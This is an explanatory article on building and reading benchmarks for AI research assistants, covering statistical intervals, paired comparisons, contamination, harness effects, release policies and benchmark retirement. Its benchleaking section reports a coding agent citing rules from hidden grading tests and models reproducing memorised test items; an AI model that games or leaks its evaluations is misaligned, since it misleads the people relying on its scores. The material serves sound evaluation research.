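$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.947\times 0.053}{25}+\frac{0.813\times 0.187}{25}}\approx 0.090$$

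where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the pass rates and *n* is the number of tasks. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −4 to 31 points. Because the interval includes zero, this calculation can't rule out that the two models are equally good.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, that each model either passes or fails each one, and that errors follow a bell curve. It is also unpaired, meaning it doesn't account for both models being tested on the same tasks. Because the pass rates here average three runs per task, the formula gives an interval that is somewhat too wide.

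Confidence intervals that assume a bell curve are unreliable for small benchmarks. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals of this kind for a single score on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes all 25 tasks, the bell-curve formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, runs from 87% to 100%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right.

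### Comparing systems question by question

A paired comparison uses the difference between two systems' scores on each question. Questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

The saving is large. Suppose a builder wants to distinguish a system that scores 80% from one that scores 85%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With one pass/fail run per question, the number of questions needed for each system is

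$$n_{\text{unpaired}}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.2875}{0.05^2}\approx 900$$

$$n_{\text{paired}}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.1475}{0.05^2}\approx 460$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the systems passes. The paired figure assumes that *d* is 15%, with the better system alone passing 10% of the questions and the weaker one alone passing 5%. If the systems' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 29% of the questions, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed. The builder can estimate *d* from a pilot test.

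On a very small benchmark, the builder can compare two systems by counting the tasks that only one of them passes. If the systems are equally good, each of those tasks is like a coin toss. A result of five to none would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and six to none about 3%. With one run per task, a gap on 25 tasks therefore has to be at least six tasks, or 24 points, to meet the 5% standard. A paired test on the three-run averages might still separate Astra from GLM, but it needs the result for each task, which can't be worked out from the two percentages.

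Comparing many systems also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Eight models form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method. The smallest of the 28 p-values must be below 0.05/28, the next smallest below 0.05/27, and so on until one fails.

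### What repeated runs add

Each model in BioStudyBench made 75 runs, three on each of 25 tasks. The first formula should use 25, not 75, because three runs of one task aren't three independent tasks. If Astra suits a particular task, it will probably do well on it every time. Using 75 would shrink the interval to about 3 to 24 points and wrongly make Astra's lead look secure.

Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

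$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

In this formula, *x* is a system's average result on a question over infinitely many runs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same question, and *K* is the number of runs per question. Running each question more times shrinks only the term containing *K*, while adding questions shrinks both terms.

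How much this matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second. Running these 25 tasks enough times will show which model is better at them, but most readers want to know which will do better on their own tasks.

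Repeated runs are still worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are tested on the same questions, variation between runs usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between typical models was 11 points with unpaired single runs. Pairing the models' results by question and averaging over repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

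The table below shows the smallest difference, in points, that a benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

| Questions | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37 | 26 | 21 | 19 |
| 200 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

These figures assume that each system's success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the two systems' success rates have a correlation of one third. The row for 25 questions is only a rough guide because it relies on the bell curve. On the same assumptions, 75 questions run once could detect a difference of 22 points, compared with 26 for 25 questions run three times. New questions are therefore better than repeats for the same number of runs, although writing them usually costs much more than repeating old ones.

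### Fresh questions are few and often related

Requiring new material rules out most of the available questions. Li and colleagues count only 268 post-cutoff reviews among the 9,107 in SciConBench, and their own benchmark ended with 25 tasks. For a pass rate near 50%, cutting the number of questions from 9,107 to 268 would widen the margin of error from about 1 percentage point to about 6. Even *LiveBench*, which draws on several kinds of material, averaged only about 55 questions per task by Bowyer and colleagues' count.

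Fresh questions also tend to come in groups, because one news event or newly released dataset can supply several. If four questions are about the same court ruling, an assistant may get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it finds the right article. The four results then provide little more information than one.

In BioStudyBench, eight of the 25 tasks use the health survey NHANES and three use FAERS, a US database of reported drug side effects. A model that handles NHANES's survey weights wrongly could fail several of the eight for the same reason. If results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$ and results from different groups are unrelated, the effective number of tasks is

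$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{n+\rho\sum_g m_g(m_g-1)}$$

where $m_g$ is the number of tasks in group *g*. With a correlation of 0.2, the 25 tasks carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to about 11. Nobody has published the real correlation, so these are only illustrations. But Miller found a large effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, as if nearly nine in ten of the questions hadn't counted.

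The same reasoning applies to rubrics. *DRBench Pro* has 44,102 criteria but only 144 questions, and its margin of error depends mainly on the number of questions because criteria can depend on the same source. For example, an assistant that never finds the university trial of AI tutors will miss every criterion that depends on it. The builder should calculate one score per question, group questions that share an event or dataset, and publish the number of groups beside the number of questions.

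### What agreement with the key measures

Adding questions can't fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators to define that ability precisely, state what they have left out and explain why the tasks represent the ability. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread weaknesses in construct validity.

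On BioStudyBench, agreement with the published finding is useful evidence of sound analysis, but Li and colleagues point out that a wrong analysis can give the right result. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a poor estimate may pass because the confidence interval is wide.

A defensible analysis can also fail. One task asks for administration's share of total costs at non-profit hospitals. The paper the task is based on reports a median of 17.9%. GLM 5.3 answered 20.42%, using costs before an accounting adjustment. It also reported 17.40%, which is closer to the paper's figure, from another column of the same data, but only as an alternative. Li and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to papers that don't state a choice of method. An accountant might have good reasons to prefer the paper's column, but choosing the other one doesn't show that a researcher can't analyse data.

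Pass/fail scoring also doesn't distinguish between admitting failure and making up an answer, a difference that matters to users. When GPT-6 Luna couldn't obtain the data for a task on deaths after medical procedures, it said so and declined to invent an estimate, but it got the same zero as a model that made up a number.

The published finding may be wrong. If two of the 25 papers contained serious errors, an analyst who made no mistakes would pass only 92% of the tasks, which is below Astra's score. At the top of the scale, a higher score could then mean a model is better at reproducing the papers' errors. Before using a paper as the answer key, the builder should have someone reproduce its main result from the data.

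A specialist can check validity more directly by reading the code and notes from a random sample of runs, without knowing which passed. Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs, and five of 20 sampled passes used unsound methods. Then only about 60% of all its runs passed using sound methods. The specialist should read failed runs too, since some will contain good work.

Even a valid score supports only a limited claim. BioStudyBench gives the model a question and names the data source, so a high score is not evidence that the model can choose a worthwhile question or weigh conflicting studies.

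### Scores belong to a model and its harness

A model can't search or run code without a harness, so every score in a test of research assistants measures the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Part of such a gap may come from how well the harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. It also argues for comparing any gain with the variation between identical reruns before crediting the harness.

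Across many tests, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 45 points and the best and worst harnesses by 9. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, model averages spanned 27.2 points, while no harness moved the average by more than 0.7. One model's overall score varied by at most 0.4 points over three identical runs, although its score on individual tasks varied by an average of 5.9 points.

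The choice of harness can have little effect on average scores but a large effect on particular models' scores. If model A scores 70% in one harness and 60% in another, and model B does the reverse, the harnesses have the same average, but the choice between them determines which model scores higher. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore runs every model in every harness several times. It divides the variation in scores into the parts due to the model, the harness, the combination of the two, and differences between repeated runs.

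A builder comparing models should run them all in the same harness, and ideally repeat the test in a second one. If the comparison is between products, each should run in its own harness, because that is what customers get. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to always keep the scoring the same, but to choose how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

### When pass/fail scoring stops ranking systems

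As systems improve, a benchmark can lose its ability to rank them long before they solve every task. Dong, Zhan and Hu studied this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (November 2026) by rescoring published runs. They sorted agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the top ten agents were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier. Together, they had solved only 91% of the tasks. Errors in the tests were larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents.

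ALE-Bench shows a different problem with pass/fail scoring. Numerical scores on its 40 programming contests separated the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, the same ten models fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, and a pass/fail score doesn't show by how much.

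Raising the pass mark only moved the problem. With the contest winner as the standard, the newer models formed two tiers, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead:

$$s=G\times\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

*G* is 1 if the answer passes a basic validity check and 0 if it doesn't. *J* is the assistant's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ is the result of a simple baseline, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the result of a strong reference solution. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert makes it four times as fast. An assistant that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program eight times as fast scores 1.5. The limit of 3 stops one extraordinary result from dominating the average.

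This score restored the three tiers on ALE-Bench. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail scoring still worked, it reduced the number of tiers from four to three.

The method suits research tasks with a quantity that can keep improving, such as the accuracy of a forecast. It doesn't suit BioStudyBench, because matching a published odds ratio to a third decimal place doesn't make the research better. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that work graded by rubric has no such quantity. If a benchmark that grades reports no longer separates the best systems, its builder will probably need harder questions or more of them.

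The advice to report cost separately applies to every kind of research task. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both passed 94.7% of their BioStudyBench runs, but Astra averaged 42 turns per run and Gemini averaged 117. Turns vary in price, so a report should also give the cost in money.

### What a score report must state

Benchmark papers often leave out details a reader needs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) audits eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and four on older question sets. It scores each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on how fully it describes each of five things: the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The harness score doesn't apply to the older question sets.

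The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. *AgentBench* scored highest of the agent papers at 0.70, while *SWE-bench* and *GAIA* each scored 0.20. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or gave a fixed identifier for the exact software environment.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures don't support their suggestion that the harness category pulled down the agent papers' average. Those papers averaged 0.44 for the harness, and leaving it out would lower their overall score to 0.36. Unreported costs explain more of the gap. The audit is also small, and one person did the scoring. It measured what the papers disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean the experiments were bad.

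The checklist below combines the audit's categories with ISED's guidance and the checks that a contamination-free benchmark needs.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability the score should measure, and the parts of research it leaves out |
| Questions | Benchmark version, number of questions and related groups, any subset used, and the dates of the answers |
| Model | Exact version, training cutoff, settings and date of the run |
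| Harness | Version, tools, prompts, limits on time and turns, and a fixed identifier for the software environment |
| Contamination | Closed-book score, search restrictions, and leaks found in the logs |
| Grading | Versions of the answer key and grader, and the grader's agreement with people |
| Precision | Runs per question, how the score combines them, and a 95% interval that allows for related questions |
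| Comparisons | Paired differences with their intervals, and any correction for testing many pairs |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money, with the date of the prices |
| Failures | Separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, timeouts and technical errors |
| Interests | Who built and paid for the test, and whether their own systems took part |

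## Releasing, refreshing and retiring the benchmark

A score report describes one edition of a benchmark, and every edition becomes less useful over time. Lai and Huang (2026), whose *FutureBench* is a set of dated questions about news events, point out that a question newer than one model's cutoff will predate the cutoff of some later model. Copying is harder to predict than this aging. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how people quickly repost new benchmarks in other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer who excludes the original may still collect the copies.

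Developers can filter benchmarks out of their training data, but the filters are narrow. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched the training data of its open models for any run of eight words shared with a benchmark, and acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and translations. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reported results.

Some developers also tune their models to tests they know. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that the incentive to do this is strong because buyers and investors use rankings to choose between models.

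### Tuning towards a test and training on it

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) uses "benchmaxxing" for optimising a model towards a test and "benchleaking" for training it on the test's own questions, answers or hidden checks. A developer who benchmaxxes might generate thousands of similar problems without using the real ones, and the model's score then tends to fall when somebody alters the tasks. A model trained on the real tasks may reproduce them word for word.

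Qin and colleagues looked for such reproductions in four public base models (models that haven't yet had the later training that turns them into assistants). They used 20 benchmarks and a continuation method:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Turn off the usual stopping signals, so that it keeps writing after its answer.
3. Compare the extra text with the rest of the test set, ignoring any question that was in the prompt.
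4. Count a question as leaked only if its full text, any options or passage, and its reference answer all match.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems together with their reference solutions. One reproduction included the original's typo "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

The researchers then gave each model zero for every question it had reproduced, and left the number of questions unchanged.

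| Base model | Original average | Average after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the rescoring is harsh, because it counts every question a model had memorised as wrong, even if the model could have solved it anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, because only the six problems it hadn't reproduced still counted as solved.

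GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, allows a fairer comparison. ERNIE reproduced about 35% of the questions and scored 59% overall. Its score on the rest, calculated from the published figures, was about 50%, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full set. ERNIE's lead on GPQA therefore probably came from leaked questions, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four.

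These findings provide little evidence about a private test written last month, because they concern old tests whose questions never change. OpenBookQA, 85% of which ERNIE reproduced, dates from 2018, and HumanEval dates from 2021.

The evidence on newer tests comes from coding agents and is less direct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that were in the hidden grading tests but not in its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and the models may have guessed some of the rules. On 89 tasks from another coding benchmark, altering the requirements or starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0%. That fits benchmaxxing, but the altered tasks may also have been harder.

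A few releases from one autumn are weak evidence that leaking is accelerating. A new benchmark should protect its grading files as carefully as its answer key, because hiding the files from the agent during a run does not help if the agent's developer can download them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs it had released in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

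Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without cheating would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

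To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns. Each model reproduced details of at least one original fix, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often this happened, so the audit shows that leaks existed but not how much they raised scores.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. However, OpenAI's evidence also pointed to contamination in its own model, and the benchmark's faulty tests would have justified retiring it even without contamination.

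Finding a replacement proved difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must be passing some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

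### Choosing a release policy

| Policy | What outsiders can check | How the test leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Questions, key and scoring | Anyone can copy it or train on it |
| Publish questions, keep answers private | Questions only | Developers can work out answers or probe the scoring server |
| Keep everything private and run a scoring service | Only what the builder discloses | Tested companies receive the questions |
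| Keep an edition private, then publish it | Everything, after a delay | Tested companies receive the questions early |

WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks, shows the problem with full publication. It has been public since 2024, and the best score rose from 43% to 98% in two years. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) admit that they can't separate real progress from memorisation because they kept no private questions.

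CritPt, the set of research-level physics problems, has public questions and private answers. According to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), its server accepts only complete batches of 70 answers, returns one overall score and limits each account to ten submissions a day. This slows down guessing but doesn't prevent it, because a participant can change one answer, resubmit the batch and see whether the score rises. One account could test a new answer to every question this way in just over a week. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a general result that the possible leakage grows in proportion to the number of submissions. Rounding the score and allowing only a few submissions per edition would reveal less about the answers.

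*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal reasoning, has 498 public cases, 500 private cases that determine the ranking, and 672 in reserve in case the private set leaks. If a model does much better on the public cases than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. The cases, including the private ones, come from court decisions dating back to 1949, which a model may have read in training, so a private benchmark still needs the dating and closed-book checks.

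A private test also loses some of its secrecy the first time the builder runs it on a commercial model, because the questions pass through the company's servers. If the company logs them, its staff could write answers and train the next model on them. The assistant's search queries may also reveal parts of the questions to a search provider. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, keeps its private set off any service that can't guarantee to delete the data or restrict its use. This rule is sensible, but a builder can rarely verify that a company has kept its guarantee. A builder can avoid both leaks by running models with downloadable weights on its own machines, with a frozen copy of the web.

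Published logs can also leak questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored no question text, but a check before release found 5,669 matches with the restricted questions in its files because the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning. The study published only the derived results and restricted access to the raw logs.

A canary string is a unique piece of random text that the builder puts in every benchmark file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has probably trained on one of the files. The string is easy to add, but it works only if developers look for it, and anyone who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave it out. OpenAI recommends protecting the files with a password as well.

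Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question as a model's internal numerical state instead of as text, so that models can answer it but can't train on it. This doesn't suit research assistants well, because most commercial products don't accept such input. The proposal also leaves the answers in plain text, and when the question asks for a report, the answer would reveal most of the question.

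The strongest objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't find the builder's mistakes. Engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public, and there is no reason to think private tests have fewer faults. For a benchmark of new research, delayed publication is probably the best compromise. The builder keeps the current edition private, lets a few independent reviewers inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, and publishes everything when the edition expires. Post-cutoff questions are only useful for a short time anyway, so outsiders don't have to wait long.

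### Comparing one edition with the next

Each refresh changes the benchmark's difficulty, whether quarterly, as planned for *LIVENEWSBENCH*, or yearly, as for *EvoBrowseComp*. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that the same score on two different sets of questions can represent different levels of ability.

Rerunning old models is the simplest way to measure how a revision changes scores. When Styles and Miller corrected errors in WorkBench, the same GPT-4 model's score rose from 49% to 57%. Any comparison of scores between the two versions has to allow for those eight points.

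Suppose an assistant scored 70% on a spring edition, and an updated version scores 62% on the autumn edition. The builder reruns three older, unchanged models on the autumn questions with the same harness and grader.

| System | Spring | Autumn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 75% | 69% | −6 |
| Old model B | 66% | 59% | −7 |
| Old model C | 58% | 50% | −8 |
| Updated assistant | 70% | 62% | −8 |

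The old models fell by an average of seven points, so harder questions explain about seven of the eight points the assistant lost. The remaining one-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

Subtracting points works badly near the top of the scale, where a harder edition can take only a little from a model that almost never fails. The builder can use log-odds instead:

$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

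The old models' log-odds fell by an average of 0.31. Adding 0.31 to the assistant's autumn log-odds of 0.49 gives 0.80, or 69% on the spring edition. A drop of 0.31 would take a model from 97% to only 96%.

This adjustment assumes that the old models hadn't trained on the spring answers. If they had, part of the drop in their scores would come from losing that advantage, and the autumn edition would look harder than it is. The reference models therefore need training cutoffs that predate the answers in both editions. Some should also have downloadable weights, so that they can still be run after their developers withdraw them.

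The builder can also put the same private questions, known as anchors, in both editions. If a system's score on the anchors stays level while its overall score falls, the new questions are probably harder. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, used a statistical model to link several benchmarks this way. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted full scores to within two or three points, but the method needed results from dozens of models. A benchmark with 25 tasks is too small for 100 anchors, so its builder will have to rely mainly on reruns.

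Anchors expire like any other question, and the builder can't use an expired one to judge a newer model. Lai and Huang recommend reporting scores on old and new questions separately, which makes an inflated score on old anchors easier to notice.

Changing the grader can shift scores even if the questions stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, upgraded its graders in August, scores rose slightly but the ranking stayed much the same. The builder should regrade the old edition's saved reports with the new grader before comparing the two editions.

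### Rules for expiry and retirement

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) advises builders to plan a benchmark's retirement when they create it. The decision is harder later, when companies have advertised their scores and the builders have a reputation to protect. The paper deliberately sets no thresholds for retirement, but builders can write down their own before the first test.

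A single question should expire when:

- it is no longer a post-cutoff question, because a newer model has joined the test;
- the question and its answer turn up together in public, for example in an assistant's search logs; or
- reviewers find a fault that they can't correct.

A whole edition should retire when:

- too few questions remain to detect the differences that matter to users;
- the leading systems no longer differ by more than chance, and more runs don't separate them;
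- the known faulty questions are as numerous as the questions the best system fails; or
- the private set leaks and there is no reserve.

A test can be worth keeping even after the top models score very high on it. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used questions that were moderately hard for models of August 2026. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the public ranking scored above the intended range. Scores still ran from 0% to 91.6%, so the test remained useful for comparing most models. A builder in this position can keep the edition for weaker systems and stop using it to rank the best ones.

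San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend posting a public notice in the same places where the benchmark was announced. They say the notice should give the reasons for retirement, the affected version, advice on reading old scores and a replacement if there is one. The builder should archive the retired questions, answer key and graders so that researchers can still check earlier results.

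## How these benchmarks compare with other ways of evaluating research assistants

A post-cutoff benchmark tests an assistant on questions that somebody has recently answered. This lets graders check the assistant's answers, but it limits the test to questions with known answers, and the questions soon become unusable because newer models may have trained on those answers. Five other methods have different trade-offs.

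| Method | Contamination risk | Realism | Cost | Speed | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff benchmark | Low until a newer model joins | Moderate | Moderate to high | Fast once built | The assistant can do new tasks of this kind |
| Project judged by the original researchers | Very low before publication | High | Thousands of dollars and days of expert time | A week or more | Specialists accept the work |
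| Rediscovery of a published result | High if the paper predates the model | Fairly high | Low per run | Hours | The assistant can get from a question to a known finding |
| Forecast of an open question | None until the outcome is known | Low for most research | Low | Weeks or months | The assistant judges uncertain events well |
| Votes by users | Low for users' own questions | Real questions, quick judgements | Low per vote | Weeks | Readers prefer its answers |
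| Effect in use | Rarely a concern | Highest | High | Months | People get more done with it |

### Projects judged by the original researchers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used questions whose answers hadn't been published. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not the papers themselves. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. Because the findings weren't online, the agent could search the open web without the blocklists or frozen copies of the web that a test on published findings needs.

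One project concerned the personas that language models take on. The other was to design a detector for changes in tabular data that make a model's predictions unreliable. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the open harness OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. The authors gave its persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and its detector paper 1 ("strong reject").

The agent handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors found its first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but it dropped them after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. In the detector project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could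 exist, which one author called "a huge leap". Both runs used less than half of the model budget.

The projects failed despite feedback. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the team saw much the same failures when it repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own harness. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested, so the scores are poor evidence about today's best assistants.

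Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

The main limit on the method is the number of authors willing to share unpublished work. Each question also works only until its paper is published, and the persona paper already has been.

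### Rediscovering published results

Published papers are much easier to find. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover findings from machine-learning papers published in 2024 and 2025. A language model turned each paper into a tree, with the broad question at the root and individual experiments at the leaves. The agent received the question one level above a main experiment and the data to use, but not the experiment's design or result.

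In one task, the agent had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long text. The published paper found a U-shaped curve, with the best accuracy when the information is at the start or end. A model grader split the agent's conclusion into separate claims and compared them with the paper's.

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 46.7 out of 100 across 30 tasks. Agents made most of their errors when planning experiments or drawing conclusions. In a task on racial bias in medical predictions, for example, the agents added race labels to patient notes without first removing the racial clues already there, so they had no proper baseline. Most of these runs date from August 2025, and current agents may do considerably better.

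Wang, Bai and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing two models' scores on tasks from before and after each model's cutoff. The table gives the average F1, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
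| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

They found no consistent advantage on the older tasks and acknowledged that the samples were small. When each difficulty level is weighted by its number of tasks, o4-mini did equally well on old and new tasks, while GPT-5 scored about 7 points lower on the new ones. Each group had only one to eight tasks, so both results are weak evidence. Even with larger samples, equal scores on old and new tasks would be weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated, as *Test of Time* showed.

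One of the highest scores, 91.7, came on the U-shape task, whose finding was already famous, so the agent may have remembered the answer. The task is also simple to carry out, which could also explain the score, and a closed-book run would have helped to tell the two explanations apart. Only an instruction kept agents from looking up the original papers, though no such lookups appear in the logs.

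Rediscovery and post-cutoff testing work well together. *BioStudyBench* is a rediscovery test that uses only papers newer than the models. A benchmark builder could also use such papers with *FIRE-Bench*'s method, which leaves more of the experimental design to the agent.

### Forecasting what nobody knows yet

The answer to a question about a future event can't leak, because it isn't yet in any training data or on any web page, although an assistant can still copy the odds from a prediction market. But Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldReasoner* that events can take months to resolve and that nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions, because the available information keeps changing.

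Their solution is to use 345 questions that already have answers and give the agent a stored collection that hides everything after a simulated date. This is faster and repeatable, but it loses the guarantee against leaks. Without any tools, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of the questions right. When Chi and colleagues removed every question that opened before the model's cutoff, its accuracy fell to 52.7%. The remaining questions may have been harder, but much of the drop is probably because the model could no longer rely on memory.

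Limiting agents to the stored collection also lowered their scores, from an average of 88.8% on the live web, where they could find the outcome itself, to 74.7% when they could read everything up to the day before the outcome.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied forecasting to science. Models with a frozen collection of papers and no internet access predicted which of four new papers would gain the most citations, what award level a paper would reach and what a professor would work on next. These outcomes had already happened, so the test relied on the models' training cutoffs and the lack of internet access to keep them from knowing the answers.

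Ye and colleagues added papers from before the cutoff to the award task to detect memorisation. Seven of the 11 models did better on the newer papers, three did worse and one scored zero on both. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.5% on the older papers and 23.1% on the newer ones. Memorisation should have raised the scores on the older papers, yet Ye and colleagues take the differences as a strong argument for post-cutoff testing. Random guessing among four award levels would get about 25%, so a score of 1.5% suggests another problem, such as repeatedly choosing the wrong level.

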